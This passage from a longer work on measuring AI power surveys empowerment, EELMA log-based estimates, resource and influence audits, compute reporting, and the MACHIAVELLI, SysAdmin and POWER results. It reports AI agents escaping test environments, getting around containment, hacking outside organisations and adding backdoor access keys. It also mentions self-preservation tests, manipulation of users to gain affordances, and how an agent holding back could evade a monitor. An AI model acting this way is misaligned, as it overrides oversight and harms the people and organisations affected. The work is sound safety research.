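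An assessor can also take costs into account. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, considers only action sequences whose total cost fits within the agent's starting budget. Suppose a payment costs the office system $1,000, a hire costs $5,000 and a contract costs nothing, and the system has $5,000 to spend. It can afford at most one hire, and only if it makes no payments. The number of tallies it can reach falls from 10 to 5. With the ledger, its end states fall from 27 to 11, which ranks it below the display's 12 even though it keeps every tool. Because Tsiokos checks the budget only at the start, the method can understate the power of a system that earns money as it goes.

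Tsiokos also shows that a mistake in the model can inflate an agent's measured empowerment. In one test, the world changed on a fixed schedule that the agent could not influence, so the correct value was 0. A model that wrongly represented the schedule as the agent's choice produced a value of 1 bit.

### The geometry of empowerment

Ji and colleagues (October 2026) distinguish two quantities called empowerment. *Potential empowerment* is the maximum described above. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information that an agent's actual behaviour produces. They also replace fixed action sequences with policies that respond to what happens along the way, which is closer to how real agents behave.

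Their main result describes potential empowerment geometrically. Each policy leads to a probability distribution over future states, and all the distributions available from a starting state form a region. Potential empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball that contains this region, where distance is Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For the vacuum cleaner with a single move, the ball is centred on a 41% chance of the kitchen and a 59% chance of the hall. The distributions for staying and moving are both 0.763 bits from that centre, so the radius is 0.763 bits, which equals the empowerment.

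The result explains why positions score highly when they are central in terms of what the agent can do, even if they are not central in space. In one simulated grid, an agent could pick up a key that opened several closed areas. The score was highest when the agent was in the middle of the grid and holding the key, so an agent that sought empowerment fetched the key first and then went to the middle.

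Ji and colleagues also ask whether empowerment helps an agent achieve goals that it learns about only later. They suppose that each state gets an independent random reward from a bell curve and that the agent then picks the best of its learned behaviours. In worlds with finitely many states, the agent's expected reward is at least about half the mutual information between its choice of behaviour and the state it ends up in, measured with natural logarithms. This supports the idea that having more options helps an agent achieve goals, but because the result is only a lower bound, it does not mean that the more empowered of two agents will do better.

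In an invented case similar to one of their counterexamples, the agent with less empowerment does slightly better on average. One agent can reach either of two destinations with certainty, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Another can aim for any of three, but it reaches its target only 80% of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two at random, so its empowerment is 0.66 bits. If the value of each destination is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected value of the best choice is 0.56 for the agent with two destinations and 0.59 for the agent with three. The third destination adds more expected value than the lower reliability takes away.

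The connection is even weaker outside this setting. In continuous worlds, Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit for smoothly varying rewards shrinks towards zero, because an agent can have countless distinguishable options that are all worth nearly the same. The guarantee also fails when rewards are more likely to vary across some states than others. Turner and colleagues give separate counterexamples for their own measure.

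### Estimating empowerment from an agent's logs

Exact calculations require a model of what every action does, and nobody has one for a language-model agent that browses the web. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) avoid this requirement with EELMA, a method that estimates empowerment from logs of what agents saw and did. It uses no information about goals or rewards.

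EELMA takes many samples from the logs, each consisting of an observation, the action that followed, and a later observation. A pretrained language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same state can get similar numbers. A neural network then learns to pick out the real later observation from a batch of alternatives taken from other runs, both from the current observation alone and from the observation and action together. If knowing the action makes the real later observation much easier to pick out, the action had a lot of influence. EELMA's estimate is the average difference, in bits, between the scores with and without the action.

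EELMA estimates effective empowerment, so it doesn't count tools the agent never uses. The estimate can therefore be far below the agent's power, and an agent that held back while someone was collecting the logs would look weak.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two text games for which they could also calculate empowerment directly. The games were a 5-by-5 grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, in which players move disks between rods. EELMA's estimates ranked the games' states much as the direct calculations did, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Asking a language model to estimate empowerment from a description and some statistics worked much worse. Its scores were 10 to 25 times too high, apparently because it counted variety in outcomes as control over them.

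EELMA is supposed to handle varied wording, but the evidence that it does is mixed. When the researchers rephrased the grid descriptions in many ways, its typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for a direct count that treated each new wording as a new state. For the Tower of Hanoi, the paper reports a typical error of 0.13 bits, but its appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits where the correct figure was 0.295. The two Tower of Hanoi results are hard to reconcile, so the claim of robustness is convincing only for the grid.

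Effective empowerment in the games also depended heavily on the agent. When agents were not told to reason step by step before acting, their estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Giving agents a memory of their last three steps raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The available moves were the same throughout, so a count of actions or reachable states would not have changed. Larger models scored higher in the Qwen2.5 family, but not in the Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2 families.

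#### Does the estimate track success?

Song and colleagues then tried EELMA on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites, with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. They compared EELMA's estimates with discounted reward, which gives less credit to an agent that takes longer to finish. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three kinds of site (GitLab, Reddit and a shop's administration pages). There was no relationship on the shopping site, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. When they pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, but none of the simpler measures they tried, such as the variety of pages visited, did better than 0.16.

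The choice of discounted reward matters a good deal. On the Reddit tasks, o3 had the highest success rate of the three OpenAI models, 17%, but the lowest estimated empowerment. GPT-4o-mini had a higher estimate even though it succeeded only 5% of the time. The estimate seems to reflect how quickly an agent changes its surroundings more than whether it eventually completes the task.

EELMA also counts influence that doesn't help with the task. Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in about 41% of its Reddit runs, often for the real Reddit, and this raised its EELMA score. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for agents with tools, EELMA correctly ranked three sizes of Qwen2.5 on airline tasks, with estimates of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74. On retail tasks, where all three failed at least 93% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many invalid tool calls, and each call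 produced a different error message, which EELMA counted as influence.

The most promising result for safety comes from a version of the shop's administration site in which the agent had to find a username and password to log in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory did this in 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o-mini never did. The estimated empowerment of typing valid credentials averaged 0.27 bits, against −0.09 for invalid ones. (True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative value reflects estimation error.) EELMA identified when the agent gained access to much more of the site, without being given any information that logging in was important. A monitor could use the same signal to detect an agent gaining access that its developers had not thought to list.

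All these agents date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the OpenAI models completed more than 18% of the WebArena tasks on any site. These results don't show whether the relationship holds for current agents, which are far more capable. Running EELMA on them should be affordable, since on WebArena it added only about 5% to the cost of collecting the runs. But as Song and colleagues acknowledge, the method does not capture an important kind of power, an agent's indirect influence on what people and other systems believe, decide and do.

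## Auditing resources and influence

An assessor can examine an agent's indirect influence by mapping the people and systems it can affect. The assessor can also audit its resources, because a list of tools does not show how much money the agent can spend.

Resources are worth measuring because a few of them make many actions possible. Money can buy labour, data or computing time. Computing power, or *compute*, can run more copies of an AI system or train a new one. Login credentials give access to every account that accepts them, and private data can help a system persuade or blackmail someone. It is easy to check that a system has $1 million, even though nobody could list everything it might do with the money.

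Organisations already audit money, computing resources and access to systems. Banks issue statements, cloud providers bill by the hour, and security teams keep registers of credentials. Two auditors who read the same bank statement should agree on the balance, even if they disagree about how much impact a payment has.

An AI system usually owns nothing, but it can direct resources that belong to others. For example, an agent might direct payments from a company's bank account. An audit of power therefore has to cover whatever the system can direct in practice, whoever owns it.

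### Affordances

An audit limited to money and hardware would be too narrow, because a system's affordances also include opportunities such as an internet connection. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues use affordances to distinguish three sets of capabilities. A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do if it had whatever affordances it needed. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Its *reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. A chatbot that is saved on a disk but not loaded has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but not the contextual one. If a model cannot add six-digit numbers but can browse the web, adding them is a reachable capability, because it can find an online calculator.

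An inventory of what a system holds today describes only its contextual capabilities. Power as a range of possible outcomes is closer to reachable capabilities, so an auditor also has to ask what the system could use each holding to get. The answer again depends on the time horizon. For example, a system with no compute today may have a lot tomorrow if it can open a cloud account.

Sharkey and colleagues say that a system's affordances depend on how widely its developer has distributed it, which interfaces and scaffolding it has, whether it interacts with the outside world during training, and what guardrails constrain it. Distribution includes the number of people the system deals with, so a model with 100 million users has greater affordances than the same model with one user, even if its tools are identical. They recommend auditing every decision that expands a system's affordances, including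 each stage of a gradual release. The audits would also cover decisions made before release, since a system in training could have unrestricted internet access or full control of a supercomputing cluster.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues advise deployers to manage three external factors: affordances, permissions and the *deployment context*, which combines the setting with the task. An AI system that transcribes archived documents for an army is in a very different context from one that helps the same army select targets.

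A plain inventory of affordances can mislead, as two of their examples show. Access to email lets a system communicate with people, while access to cloud account creation and credential management lets it allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. An inventory lists each as one item, but only the second directly lets the system gain more affordances.

Stix and colleagues also advise deployers to plan for the possibility that future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances. Such a system would use its influence to gain resources, and an auditor who checks only resources would notice too late. They acknowledge that their approach may weaken over time, both because of this manipulation and because limits on affordances make AI systems less useful. They do not estimate how much risk the approach would remove.

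### Compute that agents can spend

Compute deserves separate treatment because an AI system can convert it into labour. Pistillo and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. Agents that could allocate that much compute themselves could direct the same amount of work at a question no person had chosen.

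*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) proposes that AI companies report a set of measures to governments, each with a rough proxy.

| Measure | Proxy |
|---|---|
| Detection of problems | Share of deliberately planted flaws that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss |
| Speed of response | Time from an agent's action to a human fix |
| Automation | Level from 0 to 5 for each type of research task |
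| Resources for research | Compute that agents can allocate at their own discretion, and their access to training runs and evaluations |
| Reserved decisions | List of decisions that only people may authorise |
| Human judgement | Share of planted flawed proposals from agents that staff override |
| Breaches of limits | Description of each case in which an agent made a reserved decision |

Most of these measures concern oversight, but the one for resources concerns power directly. The speed of response could also help an assessor choose a horizon. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but another two and a half hours passed before the company ended the run.

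Pistillo and colleagues consider discretionary compute especially important because compute limits the pace of AI research. They base this on the opinion of leading researchers, who estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the compute would probably make less progress than companies make today. With more discretionary compute, agents can run more and larger experiments and start more sub-agents without asking anyone.

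An agent's discretion over its resources matters as much as their quantity. An agent that can use 10,000 chips only to make code run faster on them cannot set its own research direction, while an agent with 100 chips to use as it likes can. The measure also has to cover groups of agents that can coordinate, because a cap of 10 chips per agent does little if 1,000 agents can pool their allowances.

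The proposed measure covers only the compute that agents may use without human approval, which is closer to authority than to power. If only an instruction stops an agent from taking over other chips, its power extends to those chips too. This is a practical concern because Pistillo and colleagues report that agents with strong hacking skills have already got around restrictions meant to contain them. A company could report both the compute its agents have permission to redirect and the compute they could redirect if they ignored their instructions.

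Outsiders may also struggle to verify either figure. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the most extensive independent assessment so far, METR's at Anthropic, was originally going to verify how much compute the company devoted to safety, but that check was dropped partway through.

### Why training compute is different

Legal thresholds measure a different quantity, the compute used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. The European Commission can change this threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments have urged an update, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). At that point,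 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

Training compute is the total computation the developer used to train a model, and it doesn't change when someone gives the finished model a bank account. Discretionary compute is the rate at which agents can do new work. Agents with enough of it could train a model of their own. For example, 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 116 days.

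In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, training compute helps to determine a system's absolute capabilities, while affordances determine which of those capabilities it can exercise. A model far above the legal threshold has no power while it sits unloaded on a disk, and a model below it could have considerable power if its operator let it manage a large cluster. The threshold is therefore not a limit on power. This is not an argument against the law, which regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains.

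### Adding up unlike resources

To compare two systems' holdings, an assessor needs some way to combine dollars, chips and passwords. *Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority* proposes a weighted sum:

power from resources = *w*₁ × resource₁ + *w*₂ × resource₂ + …

The weights reflect how easily each resource converts into others, so money gets a high weight. Gooen gives no procedure for setting them.

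Market prices are the obvious way to combine different resources into one total. Suppose one system has $8,000 and 100 hours of chip time, while another has $2,000 and 3,000 hours. If an hour of chip time costs $1, the first system's total is $8,100 and the second's is $5,000. If it costs $3, the totals are $8,300 and $11,000. The ranking changes at about $2.07 an hour, so a fairly ordinary price change could reverse it even if the systems and their holdings stayed the same.

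Prices also don't measure what each system can do, because a price applies only to someone who can trade, and an AI system's deployer often restricts trade. If the first system can pay only approved stationery suppliers, its $8,000 buys no chip time. A system might also be able to buy chip time but not sell it, and a single weight for each resource cannot represent this.

The formula fails for other resources for different reasons. A second copy of a password adds nothing to the first, so the value of credentials is not proportional to their number. Some resources are useful only in combination. With equal weights, a system with two encrypted databases and no keys scores 2, the same as a system with one encrypted database and its key, but only the second system can read its data.

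An assessor could fix these problems by working out what the system could do with each set of holdings in its actual setting, but that requires a model of the world, just as estimating the impact of actions does.

An auditor can sometimes compare systems' resources without choosing weights. If one system has at least as much of every resource as another, and more of at least one, it scores higher under any positive weights. The same applies to one system over time, so an auditor can tell that an agent's holdings have grown without deciding how many dollars a chip is worth. However, a higher score means more power only if the setting allows the system to use the extra resources.

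In the running example, suppose the office system has a budget of $5,000 and the display system has no money but controls a screen worth $300. An audit at market prices ranks the office system higher, as most people would expect. Yet with the same budget, the office system came slightly behind the display, 11 to 12, in a count of end states that included costs and a dated ledger. The audit counts the office system's full budget even though the system can spend it only on fixed payments and hires. The screen's price is also the same whether or not anybody acts on what it shows.

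### Influence as trust times power

Influence is harder to audit than money because it has no equivalent of a bank statement. *Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority* scores a system's influence by multiplying each other party's trust in the system by that party's own power, then adding up the results. A system therefore gains more influence if a government minister trusts it than if a junior clerk does, which fits common sense.

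The difficulty is that the minister's power includes influence over others, possibly including the system, so the two scores can depend on each other. Gooen calls influence recursive and presents this as a feature. It also makes the definition circular, but a circular definition can still give definite scores, just as two equations can determine two unknowns.

The following calculation is not Gooen's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose each party's power is its own resources plus its influence. Party A has resources of 1, party B has resources of 10, and each trusts the other to the same degree *t*:

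A = 1 + *t* × B

B = 10 + *t* × A

Substituting the second equation into the first, and then doing the reverse, gives:

A = (1 + 10*t*) ÷ (1 − *t*²)

B = (10 + *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*²)

| Mutual trust | A's power | B's power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| 0.9 | about 53 | about 57 | 110 |
| 1 | No finite solution | No finite solution | No finite solution |

When trust is 1, A must have 1 more than B while B has 10 more than A, which is impossible.

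The parties' combined resources stay at 11, but their combined score rises to 110 when trust is 0.9, because the formula counts the same resources repeatedly. When trust is 0.5, A's score starts with its own 1 plus half of B's 10. It then gains 0.25 from A's own resources coming back through B, 1.25 from counting B's resources again, and so on until it reaches 8. As trust rises to 0.9, B's lead also shrinks, from ten times A's score to about 1.1 times. Some narrowing is reasonable, since an adviser whom a powerful person trusts completely does have a lot of power, but A gains no real power by influencing someone who influences A.

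With more parties, the formula fails at lower levels of trust. Suppose three parties all trust each other at 0.5. Each party's power contributes half its value to each of the other two scores, so the total score must equal itself plus everyone's own resources. This has no finite solution unless nobody has any resources. With eleven parties the formula fails at a trust of 0.1, and with 1,001 it fails at 0.001. A large group of cooperating AI agents could easily trust each other more than that.

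A simple fix is to multiply trust by the other party's own resources and leave out its influence. With trust at 0.5, A then scores 6 and B scores 10.5. With trust at 1, both score 11, meaning that either could get all the resources used for its own purposes, though not both at once for different purposes. This fix misses chains of influence, such as an agent that sways an assistant who sways a minister. An assessor could include those by following each chain outwards and counting each person's resources only once.

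Even the repaired formula needs a definition of trust. An assessor could measure trust by how often people follow a system's lead. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent was secretly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. To measure the agent's influence, an assessor would subtract how often people choose the option without the agent. If they would pick it half the time anyway, the agent's influence is 36 percentage points. The proposed test of planting flawed recommendations and counting how many staff override would give similar evidence from inside a company, although people who suspect a test may be more careful than usual.

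Measuring trust also misses some kinds of influence. A system can pay people, threaten them or deceive them without their knowing that it is involved. The office system can hire someone who distrusts it but wants the salary.

If the display system's screen hangs in a control room where three operators each control resources worth 10 and follow half its messages, its influence is 15. If the screen hangs in an empty lobby, its influence is zero. The office system starts with no influence, but if it hires one person who controls resources worth 2 and follows nine in ten of its instructions, its influence rises to 1.8. The display system can therefore rank far above the office system or below it, depending on where its screen hangs.

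### From MACHIAVELLI to SysAdmin

Researchers have tried to score several forms of power at once in simulated worlds. In 2023, Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games in which an AI agent reads a scene and chooses from a list of actions. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* that the benchmark defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world and measures it through four sources: physical energy in watts, money, effects on other characters' well-being, and effects on social status. The benchmark adds up all four over every scene in a game, then averages the totals over several games.

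In the unweighted sum, the choice of units determines how much each kind of power counts. Recording money in cents instead of dollars, for example, would make it count for 100 times as much relative to watts. Separate results for each kind of power are easier to interpret. Researchers report them relative to an agent that acts at random, whose score they set at 100, so it makes no difference whether money is recorded in cents or dollars.

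Mujtaba and colleagues tested agents on ten of the games. One agent learned to maximise game points, and another learned with an "artificial conscience", a penalty for actions that a classifier labelled harmful. Their own method steers a trained agent during play without changing the agent itself. Classifiers estimate how likely each available action is to involve a particular kind of power or harm, and the method combines these estimates with the agent's own preferences among the actions. The results below are for equal weighting of the two.

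| Agent | Physical power | Money | Social power | Game points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12.0 |
| Trained for points | 173 | 151 | 167 | 29.7 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 109 | 113 | 102 | 27.7 |
| Steered during play | 97 | 91 | 87 | 15.6 |

The agent that learned to win points also accumulated more of every kind of power than the random agent. Instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with most goals, predicts this result, but the games' writers decided what would earn points and may simply have rewarded powerful characters. Steering reduced power the most, but it also reduced points by nearly half. The artificial conscience brought power close to the random agent's level while keeping 93% of the points, so steering is attractive mainly when a developer cannot retrain the agent or wants to adjust its behaviour later.

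MACHIAVELLI scores what an agent does during a game. An agent that could take over a kingdom but chooses not to gets a low score, so the benchmark measures power-seeking more than power. Its results also provide little evidence about current language models, since LLaMA 2 7B, the language model that Mujtaba and colleagues tested, did barely better than random choice at winning points.

More recent work uses realistic computer tasks instead of stories. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) makes language models the administrators of a sandboxed Linux computer and measures the gap between the resources each agent acquires and what its task needs. For example, an agent asked to set up secure remote login goes beyond the task if it also adds its own access key so that it can get back in later. The benchmark also tests for self-preservation, increasing autonomy, changes to the environment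 and concealment.

Seven models attempted a total of 2,800 tasks under four conditions. Some conditions gave the agent a reason to seek power, such as a threat of termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Language models judged the logs for power-seeking. They tended to flag too much, so Azarm and colleagues used human labels to correct their verdicts. The corrected rates ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. When the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so insensitive judges probably don't explain the low rates.

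These rates are encouraging about models' behaviour in routine administration, but they are harder to reconcile with the 2026 incidents that Pistillo and colleagues list, in which agents at leading AI companies tried to hack outside organisations. Sandbox tasks may not recreate the conditions that led to those incidents.

SysAdmin's gap is also a poor measure of power, because it records only what an agent takes beyond what its task requires. An agent whose job requires control of a whole data centre would score zero if it took nothing more. The agents in the benchmark had root permissions, and so full control of a Linux machine, whether or not they tried to get anything else. Someone also has to decide what each task requires, which Azarm and colleagues acknowledge is sometimes ambiguous.

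### Are resources power at all?

According to the political theorist Keith Dowding, the philosopher Peter Morriss argues that anyone who reduces power to resources commits the "vehicle fallacy", which is to confuse an ability with the thing that provides it. For example, an engine gives a car its ability to move, but even a car with an enormous engine can't move if it is stuck in mud.

The objection has merit for AI systems, because counting an agent's resources can overstate or understate its power. An agent with access to $1 million has little power to spend it if a bank holds every payment until a person approves it. An agent with no money could have a great deal of spending power if the company's finance director does whatever it suggests.

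Dowding replies that there is no fallacy if the resources are measured correctly. For an AI system, one plausible way is to record each resource with how the system can use it and who could stop it. "$1 million" would become "$1 million that the agent can send to any supplier without approval". This entry comes close to describing an ability, but it takes more work to produce than a bank balance.

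Resources can be a useful proxy for power, even though the two are different. If an agent's discretionary compute rises tenfold in a month and nothing else about its setting changes, an auditor has good reason to think its power has increased. The proxy fails if the company instead removes an approval step, because the agent gains power while its resources stay the same.

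## Averaging success over many goals

Money, tools and reachable states matter to an agent only because of what it can achieve with them. Counting them directly can give credit for useless variety. For example, error messages raised the estimated empowerment of Song and colleagues' smaller models. A system that could only produce a thousand different error messages would have about 10 bits of empowerment but could achieve almost nothing.

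The alternative is to measure achievement directly, by working out how well the agent could do at each of many possible goals and combining the results. Turner and colleagues average rewards that can take any value, while Heitzig and Potham add up an agent's chances of attaining all-or-nothing goals.

### From one goal to POWER

For a single reward function, the optimal value of a state measures how well an agent could do from there. With the sticking door and a discount rate of 0.5, the optimal value for the robot vacuum cleaner in the hall is about 0.95 if the kitchen is worth 1 and the hall 0. If the rewards are swapped, the robot stays in the hall and collects 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to 2.

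Averaging optimal values over many reward functions gives a first measure of how well the robot can achieve a range of goals, but Turner and colleagues identify two problems with it. The robot gets credit for starting in the hall, even though it did nothing to get there. The totals also grow without limit as the discount rate approaches 1. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 2 at a discount rate of 0.5 and 100 at 0.99.

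They solve these problems by subtracting the reward for the starting state and then rescaling:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × the average of [V(*s*, R) − R(*s*)] over reward functions R

Here γ is the discount rate, R(*s*) is the reward for the starting state *s*, and V(*s*, R) is the optimal value of starting there. Rewards from the next step onwards have weights of γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ ÷ (1 − γ). Dividing by this total turns the sum into a weighted average, so POWER always lies between the lowest and highest possible reward. At a discount rate of 0.5 the total is 1, so the robot scores 0.95 for the kitchen goal and 2 − 1 = 1 for the hall goal. Its average over the two goals is 0.97.

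Two goals are not a wide range, so Turner and colleagues average over a distribution of reward functions. In their worked examples, each state gets an independent reward drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The robot's POWER is then about 0.658. It would be 2/3 if the door never stuck, and 1/2 if someone locked the robot in the hall, because the robot would then always get the hall's reward, which averages 1/2. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that with such independent rewards POWER is never lower than the average reward, so an agent with no choices scores 1/2 rather than 0.

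POWER also depends on whether an agent can stay in the states it reaches. Suppose the door never sticks, but the kitchen floor slopes so that the robot rolls back into the hall one step after it arrives. The robot can still be in either room after any number of moves, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon, the same as with a level floor. But at a discount rate of 0.5, its POWER falls from 0.67 to 0.61, because when the kitchen is the better room, the robot can spend only every other step there.

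Infinitely many reward functions are possible, but an assessor can estimate POWER from a random sample of them. Turner gives a bound showing that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, about 4,600 sampled reward functions are enough to get within 0.02 of the true value with at least 95% confidence. The number needed does not depend on the size of the world. But the assessor has to find the best policy for every sampled reward function, which requires a complete model of what each action does.

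### A choice among permanent end states

POWER has a simple formula when an agent can move in one step to any of *n* states and then stays there for good. The agent picks the state with the highest reward and collects that reward at every later step, so its POWER is the expected value of the highest of *n* rewards. For independent uniform rewards, the calculation is short:

1. The chance that one reward is below *x* is *x*, so the chance that all *n* are below *x* is *x*ⁿ.
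2. The highest reward is therefore above *x* with probability 1 − *x*ⁿ.
3. Adding up this probability over all values of *x* from 0 to 1 gives the expected highest reward, which is 1 − 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), or *n* ÷ (*n* + 1).

POWER therefore rises with the number of end states, but each additional one raises it by less. A second end state raises it by 0.167, from 1/2 to 2/3, while a thirteenth raises it by only about 0.005. An agent with a dozen options usually has at least one that is nearly as good as possible, so another option adds little.

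The falling rate comes partly from the choice of distribution. Suppose exactly one of 100 end states is worth 1, the others are worth nothing, and each is equally likely to be the valuable one. An agent that can reach *n* of them then has a POWER of *n* ÷ 100, so each extra option adds the same amount. Extra options keep their value when only one outcome will do, but quickly lose value when a near miss is almost as good as success.

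### Scoring the two systems by POWER

The same formula applies to the display and office systems if each stays permanently in the state it reaches on the third move and the discount rate is close to 1, so that the earlier states hardly matter. The display has 12 end states and a POWER of 12/13, or 0.923. The office system with a dated ledger has 27 end states and a POWER of 27/28, or 0.964. With only tallies, it has 10 end states and a POWER of 10/11, or 0.909.

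Averaging over goals gives the same ranking as counting end states, because *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) always rises with *n*. It would not solve the problem of the thousand error messages either, because with independent rewards, a goal might require any one of them. POWER excludes pointless variety only if the assessor chooses a distribution in which that variety has no value.

The scores are also close enough that a modest change in the distribution could reverse their order. If every outcome in the office were worth 5% less, the office system with a ledger would score 0.916 and fall behind the display.

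At lower discount rates, the intermediate states matter too. The display can show any of its 12 messages after each move, so its POWER is 12/13 at every discount rate. The office system with a ledger has only 3 possible states after one move and 9 after two. Turner proves an upper bound for such cases by supposing that the agent could always be in the best state reachable at each step. At a discount rate of 0.5, the first step has a weight of ½, the second ¼, and all later steps together ¼, so the office system can score at most:

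½ × 3/4 + ¼ × 9/10 + ¼ × 27/28 ≈ 0.841

The display's 0.923 is clearly higher, and the same bound shows that the display scores higher at any discount rate up to about 0.84. The office system needs three moves to reach its wide range of outcomes, so it is less useful for goals that value early results.

### What "more options" means

The choice of reward distribution can change any ranking by POWER. If the only possible goal is to be switched off, being switched off has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues still prove a result that holds for *most* distributions, and it depends on a precise definition of having more options.

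In this result, an option is the amount of discounted time the agent spends in each state under a given policy. An option is useful if it is the single best choice for some goal. State A's options contain a copy of state B's if relabelling the world's states, by swapping them in pairs, turns every useful option of B into an option of A. The theorem is that A then has at least as much POWER as B for most reward distributions, whatever the discount rate.

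For example, suppose one robot is in the hall of the two-room flat, with a door that never sticks, and another is locked in a cupboard. The second robot's only option is to stay in the cupboard for ever. Swapping the labels "cupboard" and "hall" turns this option into staying in the hall for ever, which the first robot can do. The first robot's options therefore contain a copy of the second's.

An example shows what "most" means. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, ½ and 0 to the three places. The cupboard has more POWER in the two arrangements that give it the reward of 1, and the hall has more in the other four. Turner and colleagues compare this tally to a vote, and the theorem guarantees that the hall wins or ties, whatever the three rewards are. Whenever the cupboard has more POWER, swapping its reward with the hall's produces an arrangement in which the hall has more. Each of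 these swaps produces a different arrangement, so the hall must have more POWER in at least as many arrangements as the cupboard does.

The full theorem works the same way for distributions of rewards. The tally covers every distribution that results from shuffling which states get which rewards. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, shuffling changes nothing, so the tally has only one entry and the state with the copy always has at least as much POWER.

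The claim about "most" distributions is weaker than it may sound. The tally gives every arrangement equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice. For example, a designer who wants a clean kitchen does not assign rewards to rooms at random. The theorem also compares only two states at a time. Most distributions may favour one state over a second, and most may favour the second over a third, without most doing both. The theorem does not show how large any difference in POWER is.

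The requirement for an exact copy is hard to satisfy. The office and display systems don't meet it, since the office system with its ledger scores lower than the display at a discount rate of 0.5 with independent uniform rewards, which an exact copy would rule out. A more widely applicable version of the theorem covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward, and compares only the patterns they can settle into. In a model that contains both systems, the office's 27 permanent end states include a copy of the display's 12, so the office system has at least as much POWER for most distributions. With tallies only, the office has 10 end states to the display's 12, and the result is reversed. These comparisons don't establish whether agents would actually seek high-POWER states.

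### Two objections to empowerment

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER agrees with intuition in cases where empowerment does not. They consider empowerment's choice of horizon arbitrary and give an example in which no horizon resolves the problem, because the score keeps changing between even and odd numbers of steps.

For example, suppose a ferry sails from its harbour to either of two islands and then has to return before it can sail again. After an odd number of steps it can be at either island, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it must be in the harbour, so its empowerment is 0. Its empowerment keeps alternating between these values however far ahead we look. The ferry's POWER, by contrast, approaches 7/12 as the discount rate approaches 1, assuming independent uniform rewards. This is because the ferry spends half its time at the island with the higher reward, where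 the expected reward is 2/3, and half in the harbour, where it is 1/2.

The example is a good argument against relying on a single fixed horizon, but a weaker one against empowerment in general, because ending each run at a random time, as Ji and colleagues do, would also stop the score from oscillating.

POWER has a similar problem because someone has to choose the discount rate. A developer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning knows the rate because they set it. An outside assessor comparing two language-model agents has to pick a rate, much as they would pick a horizon, and the choice can decide which system ranks higher. Turner also proves that when every state can reach every other, they all have the same POWER at a discount rate of 1, which makes the measure uninformative. Counting reachable cells in a maze is uninformative for the same reason when the horizon is long.

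Their other example has two environments with the same empowerment at every horizon. In a simple version, the environments are two countries, each with two towns and two villages. A traveller spends one night in either town and then settles permanently in a village. In the first country, each town has a road to only one village, a different one for each town. In the second, each town has roads to both. In both countries, the traveller can be in one of two places after any number of steps, so empowerment is always 1 bit.

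The second country still gives the traveller more control. In the first country, the only road from the northern town leads to the northern village, so a traveller who wants to see the northern town and live in the southern village can't do both, as they could in the second. With independent uniform rewards and a discount rate of 0.5, POWER is about 0.617 in the first country and 0.667 in the second.

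Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment might handle such cases if it measured the agent's influence over whole trajectories instead of final states. This change would work here, because the traveller has two possible journeys in the first country and four in the second. They still prefer POWER for MDPs because its definition uses optimal value directly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment over trajectories, so the objection does not apply to their version.

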